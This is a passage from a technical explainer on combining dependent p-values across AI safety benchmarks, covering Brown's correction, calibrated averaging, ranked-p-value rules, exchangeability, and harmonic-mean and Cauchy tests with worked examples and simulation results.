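These rates support the objection by Vovk and colleagues that such a test also tests independence. In the running example, X² is 67.9. If the ten benchmarks were independent, a model exactly at every limit would reach this value in about one in 2.5 million suites. If they were identical, it would do so whenever the shared p-value was at or below 0.034, or in about one in 30 suites. The Fisher p-value of 4 in 10 million is strong evidence against the joint claim that the model meets every limit and the benchmarks are independent, but much weaker evidence against the claim that the model meets every limit. To tell which part is false, the evaluator would have to measure how the p-values vary together, which takes many repetitions of the whole suite with fresh prompts.

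Vovk and colleagues cite the statistician Bradley Efron's argument that independence is unrealistic in large-scale testing, as is a common weaker assumption, a form of positive dependence. Efron's argument concerns studies with very many tests. An evaluator with ten benchmarks may know how each was built, and can sometimes establish independence from the design. The objection also matters mainly when the combined test rejects. If the test statistics are positively correlated, the correct 5% threshold is higher than 31.4, the threshold for ten independent benchmarks, so a combined statistic below 31.4 would also be below the correct threshold.

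### Brown's correction

A much higher threshold would make Fisher's statistic valid under any dependence, but an evaluator who knows the correlations can use a lower one. In 1975 the statistician M. Brown proposed keeping X² and replacing its reference distribution. Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, set out the steps. The mean of X² is still 2K, but its variance is now

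V = 4K + 2 · (sum over all pairs i < j of Cov(−2 ln p_i, −2 ln p_j))

Brown's method treats X² as a chi-squared variable with f degrees of freedom multiplied by a constant c. Such a variable has mean cf and variance 2c²f. Setting these equal to 2K and V gives

c = V/(4K) and f = 8K²/V

The combined p-value is the probability that a chi-squared variable with f degrees of freedom is at least X²/c. With independent benchmarks, V is 4K, so c = 1, f = 2K, and the result is Fisher's method. With identical benchmarks, V is 4K², so c = K and f = 2. This is also exact, because X²/K then equals −2 ln U.

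The covariances require a model of how the tests vary together. Brown assumed that each p-value comes from a one-sided test with a normally distributed test statistic, and that each pair of statistics is jointly normal with a known correlation ρ. The covariance is then a double integral. Kost and McDermott, in 2002, computed the integral numerically for correlations from −0.98 to 0.98 and fitted a cubic:

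Cov(−2 ln p_i, −2 ln p_j) ≈ 3.263ρ + 0.710ρ² + 0.027ρ³

At ρ = 1 the cubic formula gives 4, the variance of a single term. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Accurate p-Value Calculation for Generalized Fisher's Combination Tests Under Dependence*, later derived an exact series for the covariance, and its first three coefficients agree with the cubic to three decimal places. The cubic suits tests for a breach because they are one-sided. Two-sided tests need a different formula. At ρ = 0.5, Zhang and Wu's gives a covariance of about 0.98, compared with 1.81 from the cubic.

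Applied to the running example, with the same correlation between every pair of the ten benchmarks, the correction gives:

| Correlation ρ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale c | 1 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 7.9 | 10 |
| Degrees of freedom f | 20 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Corrected p-value | 0.0000004 | 0.0007 | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| False-alarm rate of uncorrected Fisher at the 5% level | 5% | 13% | 18% | 20% | 21% |

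Two benchmarks of 400 prompts need to share only 80 to have a correlation of roughly 0.2, if they count the same responses and labels for those prompts and have equal harm rates. If all ten benchmarks contained the same 80 prompts, the uncorrected method would raise a false alarm 13% of the time. The corrected p-value stays below 0.05 at every correlation in the table, so under Brown's assumptions the evaluator would still reject the global null. But the evidence is weaker after correction. At a correlation of 0.5, the corrected p-value is more than 20,000 times the uncorrected one.

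### How well the correction works

Geneticists have tested Brown's method extensively, because neighbouring genetic variants tend to be inherited together, so their tests are correlated. Cinar and Viechtbauer simulated 1,000 datasets with no real effects for each of 30,910 human genes and combined the p-values of the variants within each gene. Fisher's method gave too many false alarms, and the rate rose with the number of variants and the strength of their correlations. The false-alarm rate for the two-sided version of Brown's method averaged the intended 5% and varied less from gene to gene than the rate for any other method in the comparison. The one-sided version did worse because the tests were two-sided. A simpler correction estimates an "effective number" of independent tests and reduces X² and its degrees of freedom to match. Cinar and Viechtbauer tried four ways of estimating that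 number, and none brought Fisher's average false-alarm rate close enough to 5%.

Shared data can cause the same problem even when the studies are otherwise separate. *Uncovering Oncogenic Mechanisms of Tumor Suppressor Genes in Breast Cancer Multi-Omics Data* combines p-values from comparisons that use the same normal breast tissue samples as controls. The shared controls made the p-values correlated and inflated Fisher's statistic, so the researchers used a version of Brown's method that estimates the covariances from the data. A safety evaluator would face a similar problem when comparing a new model with the same stored responses from an old model on several benchmarks.

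Brown's method remains approximate because X² doesn't generally have a scaled chi-squared distribution. Matching the mean and variance gets the centre and spread right, but small p-values depend on the far upper tail, which can be heavier than that of the fitted distribution. Zhang and Wu tested Brown's method in 1,404 simulated settings, using the exact variance so that any error came from the shape of the fitted distribution. The method was accurate at the 5% level, but at stricter levels its false-alarm rate exceeded the intended rate by a growing factor. At a level of 2.5 in a million, which geneticists use when testing 20,000 genes, the rate was at least ten times too high in more than a quarter of the settings and up to about 200 times too high. Zhang and Wu's method also uses the skewness and kurtosis of X², which describe its asymmetry and the weight of its tails, and stayed close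 to the intended rate at every level. An evaluator making a single decision at the 5% level has little need of this refinement, but it matters more to someone who screens hundreds of models and needs a much stricter level for each.

Errors in the correlations are a greater concern for safety benchmarks. Ten benchmarks have 45 pairs, and no pair's correlation can be estimated from published average scores. If the evaluator assumes a correlation of 0.2 for every pair but the true value is 0.5, the formulas above give the corrected test a false-alarm rate of about 10% instead of 5%. The objection about joint hypotheses therefore still applies in a milder form, because a rejection may mean that the model breaches a limit or that the evaluator has underestimated the correlations.

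### Two uses of Fisher's method on language models

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) give an example of a sound justification for Fisher's method in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They test the null hypothesis that two models with public weights began training from separate random starting weights, against the alternative that one model derives from the other.

A language model of this kind consists of a stack of blocks, each with many hidden units. Reordering the units within a block, along with their connections, leaves the model's output unchanged. Standard random initialisation makes every ordering equally likely, and ordinary training treats all orderings alike. The test compares two models by pairing each hidden unit in one with a similar unit in the other. If the models were initialised separately, this pairing is a random shuffle. If one derives from the other, units tend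 to pair with those in the same position. The test measures this tendency with a rank correlation, which gives a p-value for the block.

The units in one block can be reordered without affecting those in another. Zhu and colleagues use this to prove that, under the null hypothesis, the pairings in any two blocks are independent. Fisher's method requires all the blocks to be jointly independent, which follows from the same argument if every block is shuffled at once. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models, each with 32 blocks. The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs, with combined p-values of practically zero.

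This proof largely answers the objection of Vovk and colleagues. The same facts about training that make each p-value valid also make the p-values independent under the null hypothesis. If those facts hold, the blocks' p-values can be dependent only when the null hypothesis is false, so their dependence can't cause a false rejection.

Zhu and colleagues also built a second test for models with different architectures or deliberately disguised weights. They have no proof for this test but still combine the blocks' p-values with Fisher's method. When they checked it on the 141 unrelated pairs, the combined p-values were close to uniform. This check can detect a false-alarm rate of 20%, which would produce about 28 rejections at the 5% level instead of the 7 or so expected from a correct test. It can't rule out a rate of 8%, which would produce about 11, and it is weak evidence about very small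 p-values. The 141 pairs also reuse the same 21 models, so they carry less information than 141 separate pairs would. A safety evaluator copying this check would need many models already known to meet every limit.

*You've Changed*, a study of silent changes to models behind an interface, has a weaker basis for using Fisher's method. It compares two collections of generated text on word count, sentiment and lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is), then combines the three p-values on the grounds that these features are "arguably independent". But all three are measured on the same texts, and the paper notes that lexical diversity measures are sensitive to text length. An unusual run of long texts could therefore affect the p-values for both word count and lexical diversity. Combining only three tests can raise the false-alarm rate less than combining a large suite, but the rate would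 still be 12% if the three tests were identical.

Assuming independence also brought no measurable gain. The researchers mixed text from two models and tried to detect small differences in the proportions. With 11,000 texts, Fisher's method on the three chosen features detected every difference of 4 percentage points and none of 3. Bonferroni's test, which doesn't require independence, gave the same results on all the available features. With 22,000 texts, both methods detected every difference of 3 points and none of 2.

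Benchmarks in a safety suite can cover different subjects and still be dependent, just as different features of the same text can be. To establish independence, the evaluator has to identify each source of chance variation and confirm that no two benchmarks share it.

When benchmarks overlap only within separate groups, the evaluator can use Bonferroni's test within each group and Fisher's method across the groups. Suppose benchmarks 1 to 5 in the running example share prompts with each other, as do benchmarks 6 to 10, but the two groups have no prompts in common. Bonferroni's test gives a p-value of 5 × 0.004 = 0.02 for the first group and 5 × 0.035 = 0.175 for the second. Both p-values are valid whatever the overlap within each group, and Fisher's method can combine them because they are independent of each other. X² is 11.3 on 4 degrees of freedom, and the combined p-value is 0.023. That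 is lower than the 0.04 from Bonferroni's test on all ten benchmarks, and it requires independence only between the two groups.

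## How does calibrated averaging stay valid under any dependence?

Calibrated averaging multiplies the mean p-value by a constant large enough to allow for the worst possible pattern of dependence, which makes it valid under arbitrary dependence. It therefore needs neither the correlations between benchmarks, which Brown's correction requires, nor groups that share no source of chance variation, which the grouped test requires. In the running example, the ten p-values average 0.0691. Twice that is 0.138, so this version of the rule does not reject the global null at the 5% level.

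### Merging functions and their constants

Vovk and Wang define a merging function as a rule F that never decreases when one of its inputs increases, and for which F(U₁, …, U_K) is a valid p-value whenever each U_k is uniform between 0 and 1, however the U_k depend on one another. Uniform inputs are the hardest case, because for any valid p-value one can construct a uniform variable that never exceeds it. F is therefore at least as large for the real p-values as for these uniform variables, so it also works for p-values that are valid but conservative, such as those computed from counts.

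The means that Vovk and Wang study have the form

M_r = ((p₁^r + … + p_K^r)/K)^(1/r)

Setting r = 1 gives the arithmetic mean and r = −1 the harmonic mean. The geometric mean is the limit as r approaches 0, and the minimum and maximum are the limits as r goes to −∞ and +∞.

The multiplier for each mean depends on how small the mean can be on an event of probability ε. In the least favourable arrangement, all K p-values fall between 0 and ε on the same event, each spread uniformly over that range, with high values offsetting low ones so that the mean is always the same. For the arithmetic mean, that value is ε/2, the average of a uniform variable on that range, so the multiplier must be 2. For the geometric mean, the average of the logarithm is ln ε − 1, so the mean is ε/e and the multiplier is e, about 2.72. The same calculation gives a multiplier of (r + 1)^(1/r) for the power mean with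 any exponent r above −1. It fails for the harmonic mean because the average of 1/u for u between 0 and ε is infinite, so the multiplier has to grow with the number of tests.

Applied to the running example, the rules give:

| Mean | r | Multiplier | Multiplier at K = 10 | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (Bonferroni) | −∞ | K | 10 | 0.040 |
| Harmonic | −1 | grows like ln K | 4.56 | 0.078 |
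| Geometric | 0 | e | 2.72 | 0.091 |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.138 |
| Quadratic | 2 | √3 | 1.73 | 0.193 |
| Maximum | +∞ | 1 | 1 | 0.300 |

Only Bonferroni's rule rejects at the 5% level, but which rule gives the smallest combined p-value depends on the data. In the earlier example of ten p-values of 0.02, twice the arithmetic mean is 0.04, which rejects, while Bonferroni's rule gives 0.20.

Several of these constants are older than Vovk and Wang's paper. Ludger Rüschendorf proved the factor of 2 in 1982, Xiao-Li Meng rediscovered it in the 1990s, and Lutz Mattner found the factor e. Vovk and Wang extended the results to the whole family with tools from mathematical finance. A bank may know the distribution of each possible loss but not how the losses depend on each other. Finding the worst case for their total is the same mathematical problem as finding the worst case for a mean of p-values.

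The harmonic constant needs care. Its exact value is

a = (y + K)²/((y + 1)K), where y solves y² = K((y + 1) ln(y + 1) − y)

For K = 10 the solution is y ≈ 23.26, which gives a multiplier of a ≈ 4.56. The multiplier is about 7.5 for 100 tests and 9.1 for 400. A table in the 2018 version of Vovk and Wang's paper lists 1.98 for ten tests, which is the multiplier divided by ln K, as the heading in their later manuscript makes clear. Someone who used 1.98 as the multiplier would get 0.034 in the running example and reject the global null without justification. A simpler multiplier, e ln K, is valid for any K above 2 but is larger, at 6.26 for K = 10.

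Vovk and Wang prove that if multiplying one of these means by a constant keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit at one significance level, it does so at every level. So an evaluator who tests only at the 5% level still can't use a smaller constant.

### Rules based on ranked p-values

Instead of averaging, the evaluator can use a single p-value from the ranked list. In 1978 Bernhard Rüger showed that

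(K/k) · p₍ₖ₎

is valid under arbitrary dependence, where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value and k is chosen in advance. A counting argument proves it. If every null hypothesis is true, each p-value falls at or below kα/K with probability at most kα/K, so the expected number that do is at most kα. Rüger's rule rejects only when at least k of them do. If that happened with probability greater than α, the expected number would be greater than kα.

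Setting k = 1 gives Bonferroni's rule. With ten benchmarks, k = 5 gives twice the fifth smallest p-value, which is roughly twice the median. In the running example, k = 5 gives 0.060 and k = 3 gives (10/3) × 0.012 = 0.040.

Gerhard Hommel's 1983 rule removes the need to choose k. It takes the smallest of the K results from Rüger's rule and multiplies it by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 2.93 for ten tests. In the running example, the smallest result is 0.040, so Hommel's p-value is 0.117. R. J. Simes proposed the same rule without the multiplier in 1986. His version gives 0.040, but it relies on independence or certain forms of positive dependence to be valid.

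### Proof that twice the average is valid

The proof uses e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, interpret an e-value as the amount returned by a one-unit bet against the null hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, the bettor makes no profit on average, so a large return is evidence that it is false.

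Markov's inequality turns this evidence into a test. A non-negative quantity with expected value m reaches a level c with probability at most m/c, because otherwise those outcomes alone would push the expected value above m. An e-value has an expected value of at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so it reaches 20 with probability at most 5%.

A calibrator is a function f that converts p-values to e-values. It is non-negative and decreasing, equals 0 above 1, and has an area of at most 1 under its curve between 0 and 1. If U is uniform between 0 and 1, the expected value of f(U) is that area. A valid p-value P falls at or below any given level no more often than U does, and f is decreasing, so the expected value of f(P) is also at most 1.

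The calibrator for the arithmetic mean is

f(x) = max(0, 2 − 2x)

Its graph falls in a straight line from 2 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1, and the triangle under it has area 1. Applying f directly to the p-values would give a useless test, because f never exceeds 2 and rejection at the 5% level requires an e-value of 20. The proof instead fixes the significance level α and applies f to p/α. The triangle keeps its height but is now only α wide, so its area is α. When every null hypothesis is true,

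E[f(p_k/α)] ≤ α for every k

Let A be the average of f(p₁/α), …, f(p_K/α). The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, whether or not the terms are independent, so E[A] ≤ α. This step is why dependence doesn't matter, since no other step involves more than one p-value's distribution. Markov's inequality then gives

P(A ≥ 1) ≤ α

In the language of e-values, A/α is an e-value, and the test rejects when it reaches 1/α.

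It remains to connect A with the ordinary average p̄. Since f(x) is never less than 2 − 2x,

A ≥ 2 − 2p̄/α

If 2p̄ ≤ α, the right-hand side is at least 1, and so A is too. Therefore

P(2p̄ ≤ α) ≤ P(A ≥ 1) ≤ α

This holds for every α between 0 and 1, so 2p̄ is a valid p-value.

*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) devotes a chapter to combining dependent p-values this way. *Combining exchangeable p-values* (Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas, 2025) shows that the other standard rules follow the same steps with different calibrators. The geometric mean uses −ln x for x up to 1. Rüger's rule uses a function equal to K/k for x up to k/K and 0 beyond, which reproduces the counting argument.

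### Why a smaller multiplier fails

Some forms of dependence make any multiplier below 2 invalid. Suppose there are two benchmarks, and let U be uniform between 0 and 1. If U is at or below α, then p₁ = U and p₂ = α − U. Otherwise, both equal U. Each p-value is uniform on its own, so each is valid. But with probability α, their mean is exactly α/2.

With a multiplier c below 2, the combined value then equals cα/2 with probability α, and cα/2 is less than α. For c = 1.8 and α = 0.05, the combined value is at or below 0.045 in at least 5% of runs, but a valid p-value can be that small in at most 4.5% of runs.

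Adding more benchmarks doesn't help, because the mean p-value can still be α/2 with probability α. An example with ten benchmarks starts by giving each one a random decimal between 0 and 1. At every decimal place, the digits 0 to 9 are dealt at random, one to each benchmark. Each decimal is uniform between 0 and 1 because its digits are random and independent from one place to the next. The ten digits at each place average 4.5, so the ten decimals always average 0.4999…, which is 0.5. With probability α, the p-values are these decimals multiplied by α, so their mean is α/2. The rest of the time, all ten benchmarks have the same p-value, drawn uniformly between α and 1.

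In both constructions, a low p-value on one benchmark comes with higher ones elsewhere. Shared prompts and a shared judge would more often move p-values in the same direction, so a real suite is unlikely to resemble this worst case. If all ten benchmarks were identical and the model were exactly at its limit, twice the average would be 2U, and the false-alarm rate at the 5% level would be 2.5%. If they were independent, the rate would be less than one in a trillion. Being this conservative is the drawback of a test that stays valid under every pattern of dependence, including patterns that benchmarks probably never produce.

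### Fisher's statistic with a higher threshold

Fisher's method and the geometric mean both depend only on the product of the p-values. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) describes Fisher's method as what the geometric mean yields under independence.

No constant multiplier can make the raw product valid. If all K p-values equal the same uniform U, the product is U^K, and c · U^K is at or below t with probability (t/c)^(1/K). For any c, this probability exceeds t once t is small enough. Cella (2026), in *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion*, faces a similar problem when combining functions that behave like p-values at the true value of an unknown quantity. The usual combinations, including products and averages, are not guaranteed to be valid without further adjustment.

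Taking the K-th root solves the problem, because the geometric mean of identical p-values is just their common value. The rule "e times the geometric mean is at or below α" can then be rewritten in terms of Fisher's statistic:

−2 (ln p₁ + … + ln p_K) ≥ 2K (1 + ln(1/α))

With ten benchmarks and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 20 × (1 + 2.996) = 79.9. The running example's 67.9 is more than twice the 31.4 that Fisher's method requires, but it is too small to reject the null under arbitrary dependence.

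A model exactly at every limit would reach 79.9 about four times in a billion if the ten benchmarks were independent, and 1.8% of the time if they were identical. A better constant can't lower the threshold much. Vovk and Wang calculated the exact multiplier for the geometric mean, which is 2 for two p-values and within 1% of e for five or more. With ten p-values, using it would lower the threshold by only about 0.001.

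### Weights and layers

Some benchmarks deserve more influence than others, perhaps because they have more prompts or concern more serious harm. Twice a weighted average,

2 (w₁p₁ + … + w_Kp_K)

is also valid if the weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and are fixed in advance. The proof is the same as before with a weighted average in place of A. If one benchmark has a weight w greater than one half, Vovk and Wang show that the multiplier can fall to 1/w. The combined value is then that benchmark's own p-value plus a non-negative amount from the others, so it can't be smaller than a p-value already known to be valid. For the geometric mean, the threshold of α/e also stays the same with unequal weights, as *Testing with p*-values* (2020) shows.

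The choice of weights can greatly change the combined p-value. In the running example, it is 0.080 if benchmark 1 has half the total weight and the other nine share the rest equally, but 0.343 if benchmark 10 has half the weight instead. An evaluator who chose the weights after seeing the results could favour the benchmarks with the smallest p-values, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

A merging function outputs a valid p-value, so the evaluator can merge it again. Suppose benchmarks 1 to 5 test for dangerous information and benchmarks 6 to 10 for abusive language. Twice the average is 0.030 in the first group and 0.246 in the second. Applying Bonferroni's rule to these two values gives 0.061, compared with 0.138 for twice the average of all ten. As before, the evaluator must choose the groups and the rules in advance.

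Combining p-values in layers can also weaken the evidence. Taking twice the average within each group and then twice the average of the two results gives 0.276, double the single-layer value, because the factor of 2 is applied twice. Bonferroni's rule avoids this when the groups are equal in size, because multiplying by 5 within each group and by 2 across them is the same as multiplying by 10 once.

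An evaluator can guard against a poor choice of rule by trying more than one and correcting for the extra attempts. Reporting the smaller of Bonferroni's p-value and e times the geometric mean would not be valid, because the evaluator would have two chances of a false alarm. Doubling the smaller value makes it valid, by Bonferroni's rule applied to the two outputs. In the running example this gives 2 × 0.040 = 0.080, so the evaluator can no longer reject the null hypothesis. Vovk and Wang show that a factor smaller than 2 would fail for this pair of rules when K is large enough.

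### Rules that cannot be improved

The proof for twice the average discards some evidence. It replaces f(p/α), which is never negative, with 2 − 2p/α, which is negative when p > α. A benchmark with a large p-value then cancels evidence from the others, although the proof doesn't require this. In the running example at α = 0.05, the average of 2 − 2p/α is −0.76, while the average of f(p/α) is 0.76. Neither reaches 1, but the second is much closer.

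Vovk and colleagues use this slack to construct better rules. Instead of testing whether 2p̄ ≤ α, the evaluator tests directly whether the average of f(p/α) is at least 1. The combined p-value is the smallest α at which this happens. For the arithmetic mean, it is the smallest value of

2 (p₍₁₎ + … + p₍ₘ₎)/(2m − K)

over all m greater than K/2. With ten benchmarks, m runs from 6 to 10. The minimum in the running example is at m = 8, where the eight smallest p-values add up to 0.241 and the result is 0.482/6 = 0.080. Ordinary calibrated averaging uses only m = 10 and gives 0.138. The improved rule is also less sensitive to poor results at the top of the list. Raising the largest p-value from 0.300 to 1 would increase twice the average to 0.278 but leave the improved value at 0.080.

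The improvements for the other rules work in a similar way:

| Rule | Original p-value | Improved p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.080 |
| Geometric mean | 0.091 | 0.073 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.078 | 0.073 |
| Hommel | 0.117 | 0.070 |
| Bonferroni | 0.040 | no improvement possible |

The improved values need no further assumptions, so an evaluator has no statistical reason to prefer the originals, though the originals are easier to calculate and explain.

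Vovk and colleagues call a merging function admissible if no other merging function gives a result that is never larger and sometimes smaller. Bonferroni's rule is admissible, as are the improved geometric and harmonic rules. The improved Hommel rule is admissible when K is not prime, and no symmetric rule improves on it for any K. Their proof of admissibility does not cover the improved arithmetic rule. They also prove that every admissible rule whose output scales in proportion to its inputs comes from the recipe above, which calibrates the p-values at level α, takes a weighted average, and rejects when the average reaches 1.

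With only two benchmarks, averaging has no advantage over Bonferroni's rule. Averaging gives a combined p-value of p₁ + p₂ (twice the mean), which is never less than the twice the smaller p-value that Bonferroni gives.

Better calibrators can lower the p-value only so far. Vovk and colleagues prove that no symmetric merging function, meaning one that ignores the order of the benchmarks, can give a smaller result than Simes's function, which gives 0.040 in the running example.

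In one possible suite, the ten benchmarks receive the p-values 0.004, 0.008, 0.012, …, 0.040 in random order with probability 0.04, and otherwise all ten p-values are 1. Each benchmark then receives each of the ten small values with probability 0.004. Its p-value is therefore at most 0.004 with probability 0.004, at most 0.008 with probability 0.008, and so on, so every p-value is valid. A symmetric rule gives the same result β for every ordering of the small values, so its output is at most β with probability at least 0.04. If the rule is valid, β must be at least 0.04. The running example's ranked p-values are all at least as large as the corresponding values here, so the rule's result for them can't be smaller than β.

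Bonferroni's rule gives 0.040, so no symmetric rule can give a smaller p-value for these ten p-values without an assumption about dependence. To get a smaller one, the evaluator must either treat the benchmarks differently from one another or know something about how their results vary together.

### What exchangeability adds

One useful assumption is exchangeability, meaning that reordering the p-values doesn't change their joint distribution. Exchangeable p-values may be strongly dependent, but every pair must be dependent in the same way. An evaluator gets such p-values by repeating one randomised procedure on the same data. For example, she might repeatedly split a pool of prompts at random, using one part to calibrate a judge and the other to test the model.

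For exchangeable p-values, Gasparin and colleagues replace twice the overall average with the smallest running value:

the minimum over m of 2 (p₁ + … + p_m)/m

The evaluator adds the p-values to the average in the order the procedure produced them. The evaluator can keep adding splits and stop when the result stabilizes, and the false-alarm guarantee still holds. The proof replaces Markov's inequality with a version that bounds the chance that any running average is too large.

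The gain comes entirely from using the order of the p-values. Gasparin and colleagues prove that any symmetric rule that is valid for exchangeable p-values is also valid under arbitrary dependence, so exchangeability can't justify a smaller multiplier for the overall average. For example, the ten p-values in the digit-dealing example are exchangeable and still need the full factor of 2. Bonferroni's rule gains nothing from using the order, because the smallest running minimum is the overall minimum.

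Different benchmarks are rarely exchangeable. For example, benchmarks 1 and 2 may share half their prompts while benchmark 3 shares none. The table in the running example also lists the p-values from smallest to largest. Applying the running rule to that list would give 2 × 0.004 = 0.008, which is not valid because the results determined the order.

If the p-values are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, putting them in an order fixed in advance can help the combined test detect real effects. Gasparin and colleagues simulated ten studies, each with 10 to 100 observations of its own plus 25 shared by all ten. They scaled the test statistics so that the p-values were exchangeable when there was no effect. The combined test detected real effects more often when the largest studies came first than when they came last.

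### Using random numbers

Randomly shuffling the benchmarks makes their p-values exchangeable whatever the original dependence, so the running rule is then valid. But the result depends on the shuffle. In the running example, the test rejects at the 5% level whenever one of benchmarks 1 to 4 comes first, and it can't reject if benchmark 8, 9 or 10 comes first.

Gasparin and colleagues also give rules that use a single random number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and independently of the data. These rules replace the threshold of 1 for the average A with U, which removes the slack that Markov's inequality usually leaves. Twice the average becomes 2p̄/(2 − U), and the geometric rule becomes e^U times the geometric mean. Neither value is ever larger than the original. In the running example, the arithmetic version ranges from 0.069 to 0.138, so it never rejects at the 5% level. The geometric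 version ranges from 0.034 to 0.091 and rejects if U is below about 0.40.

Both rules have valid false-alarm rates, but they would be hard to defend in a decision about releasing a model, because two evaluators with identical results could draw different values of U and reach opposite verdicts. Gasparin and colleagues warn that someone could also redraw U until they got the result they wanted. In the running example, an evaluator who wanted to reject would succeed about 92% of the time with the geometric rule and five draws.

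They suggest replacing the external random number U with one of the p-values when that p-value is independent of all the others together. The evaluator then combines the rest. Suppose benchmark 1 has its own prompts, fresh responses and separate human scorers, while the other nine overlap in unknown ways. The geometric mean of those nine p-values is 0.0425, and multiplying it by e^0.004 gives 0.043, so the evaluator rejects the global null. If a different benchmark were the independent one, the result would be between 0.033 and 0.043. The original geometric rule, which doesn't use the independence, gives 0.091, so the evaluator would not reject. To use the independence, the evaluator has to establish it from the design and name the benchmark before seeing the results.

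## Do the harmonic mean and Cauchy methods give validity at a lower price?

The harmonic mean of the ten p-values in the running example is 0.017. To make it valid under arbitrary dependence, the evaluator has to multiply it by 4.56, which gives 0.078 and no rejection at the 5% level. Two methods popular in genetics, Daniel Wilson's harmonic mean p-value and Liu and Xie's Cauchy combination test, use a much smaller correction. Both give about 0.017 for the running example and reject the global null, without requiring the correlations between benchmarks. But the proofs of their accuracy apply in the limit of very small significance levels, and evaluators usually work at 5%.

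### The two formulas

Wilson (2019), in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, computes

1 / (w₁/p₁ + … + w_K/p_K)

with weights that add up to 1. In the running example with equal weights, the reciprocals range from 250 for benchmark 1 to 3.3 for benchmark 10. Their average is 58.8, and 1/58.8 is 0.017. Wilson notes that a small harmonic mean can be read directly as an approximate p-value, but recommends a slightly stricter threshold, derived for a large number of independent tests. At the 5% level, it is 0.040 for ten tests, 0.036 for 100 and 0.027 for a million. Converted to a p-value in the same way, the running example's result is about 0.019.

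Liu and Xie's test, published in 2020, transforms each p-value into

tan(π(1/2 − p))

and averages the results. If the average is T, the combined p-value is 1/2 − arctan(T)/π. In the running example, the transformed values range from 79.6 to 0.7, T is 18.6, and the combined p-value is 0.017. When p is small, the transformed value is close to 1/(πp), which is why the two methods nearly agree.

A uniform p-value transformed in this way has a standard Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has such heavy tails that its mean doesn't exist. The average of independent standard Cauchy variables is also standard Cauchy, and so is the average of identical ones. The test is therefore exact at every level when the benchmarks' p-values are either independent or identical. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Chen, Liu, Tan and Wang) proves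 that no other generalised mean has this property for every number of tests.

### Why dependence matters less at very small levels

If U is uniform between 0 and 1, its reciprocal 1/U exceeds x with probability 1/x. This probability falls so slowly that, when the average of K independent reciprocals reaches a large value x, the usual reason is that one of them has reached about Kx by itself. Each does so with probability 1/(Kx), and there are K of them, so

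P(average ≥ x) ≈ K · 1/(Kx) = 1/x

If the benchmarks are identical, the average is 1/U, which is also at least x with probability 1/x. In both cases, the harmonic mean is at or below a small level t with probability close to t.

A single small p-value affects Fisher's statistic less than it affects the sum of reciprocals, because −2 ln p grows more slowly than 1/p as p shrinks. In the running example, benchmark 1 contributes 43% of the sum of reciprocals but only 16% of Fisher's sum. Fisher's statistic usually becomes large because many terms are moderately large together, and positive correlation makes that more common.

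For benchmarks that are neither independent nor identical, the argument depends on two p-values rarely being extreme together. Suppose two one-sided tests have jointly normal statistics with a correlation of 0.5. If one p-value is at or below 0.05, the other is too with probability 24%. At a level of 0.001, that probability is 5%, and it approaches zero as the level shrinks further. At the 5% level, though, the two p-values are still often extreme together.

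### What the theorems guarantee

Chen and colleagues state the main result for a fixed number of uniform p-values, where each pair of test statistics is jointly normal. For both methods,

P(combined p-value < t) / t → 1 as t → 0

Liu and Xie had already proved this for the Cauchy test. Yang and Xue extend it to a growing number of tests and to p-values that are only approximate. They require that the probability of two extreme terms occurring together be negligible compared with the probability of one. They also require that the error in each approximate p-value be small relative to the tiny probability being estimated. An absolute error of 0.0005 is harmless at the 5% level but would be a 50% error at a level of 0.001.

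These results describe a limit, so they don't give a false-alarm rate at 5%, where the ratio could be well above 1. They also don't cover arbitrary dependence, even at very small levels. The previous section described a suite in which, with probability 0.04, ten benchmarks receive the p-values 0.004, 0.008, …, 0.040 in random order. Their harmonic mean is 0.014, so a combined value this small occurs in 4% of suites. In the worst case for ten tests, the false-alarm rate is 4.56 times the threshold at any level. Wilson's threshold of 0.040 could therefore give a false-alarm rate of up to 18%.

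Used directly as a p-value, the harmonic mean is slightly too small even for independent tests. At least k of the reciprocals are 1/p₍ₖ₎ or more, so the harmonic mean can't exceed Kp₍ₖ₎/k for any k. Simes's p-value is the smallest of these K bounds, so the harmonic mean can't exceed it. With independent uniform p-values, Simes's p-value is exactly uniform, so the harmonic mean falls below t with probability greater than t. For ten independent tests, Wilson's approximation puts the false-alarm rate at about 6.6% instead of 5%. *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* (2024) finds the same bias under a wide range of dependence and notes that no single multiplier corrects it for every number of tests.

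### False-alarm rates in simulations

Yang and Xue tested both methods in the same pass/fail simulations as Fisher's method, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of tests. They used the harmonic mean itself as the combined p-value, without Wilson's adjustment. For comparison, they included a mean with exponent −5, multiplied by Vovk and Wang's constant to make it valid under any dependence. This method gives 0.050 in the running example. The ranges below cover suites of 100 to 800 tests.

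| Intended rate | Cauchy | Harmonic mean, unadjusted | Vovk and Wang's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7–10.5% | 9.5–11.6% | 2.6–3.3% |
| 1% | 1.4–1.7% | 1.4–1.7% | 0.6–0.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.11–0.12% | 0.11–0.12% | 0.06–0.09% |

The results agree with the theory. At a level of 0.1%, both methods have a false alarm rate close to the intended one, but at 5% they give about twice as many false alarms as they should.

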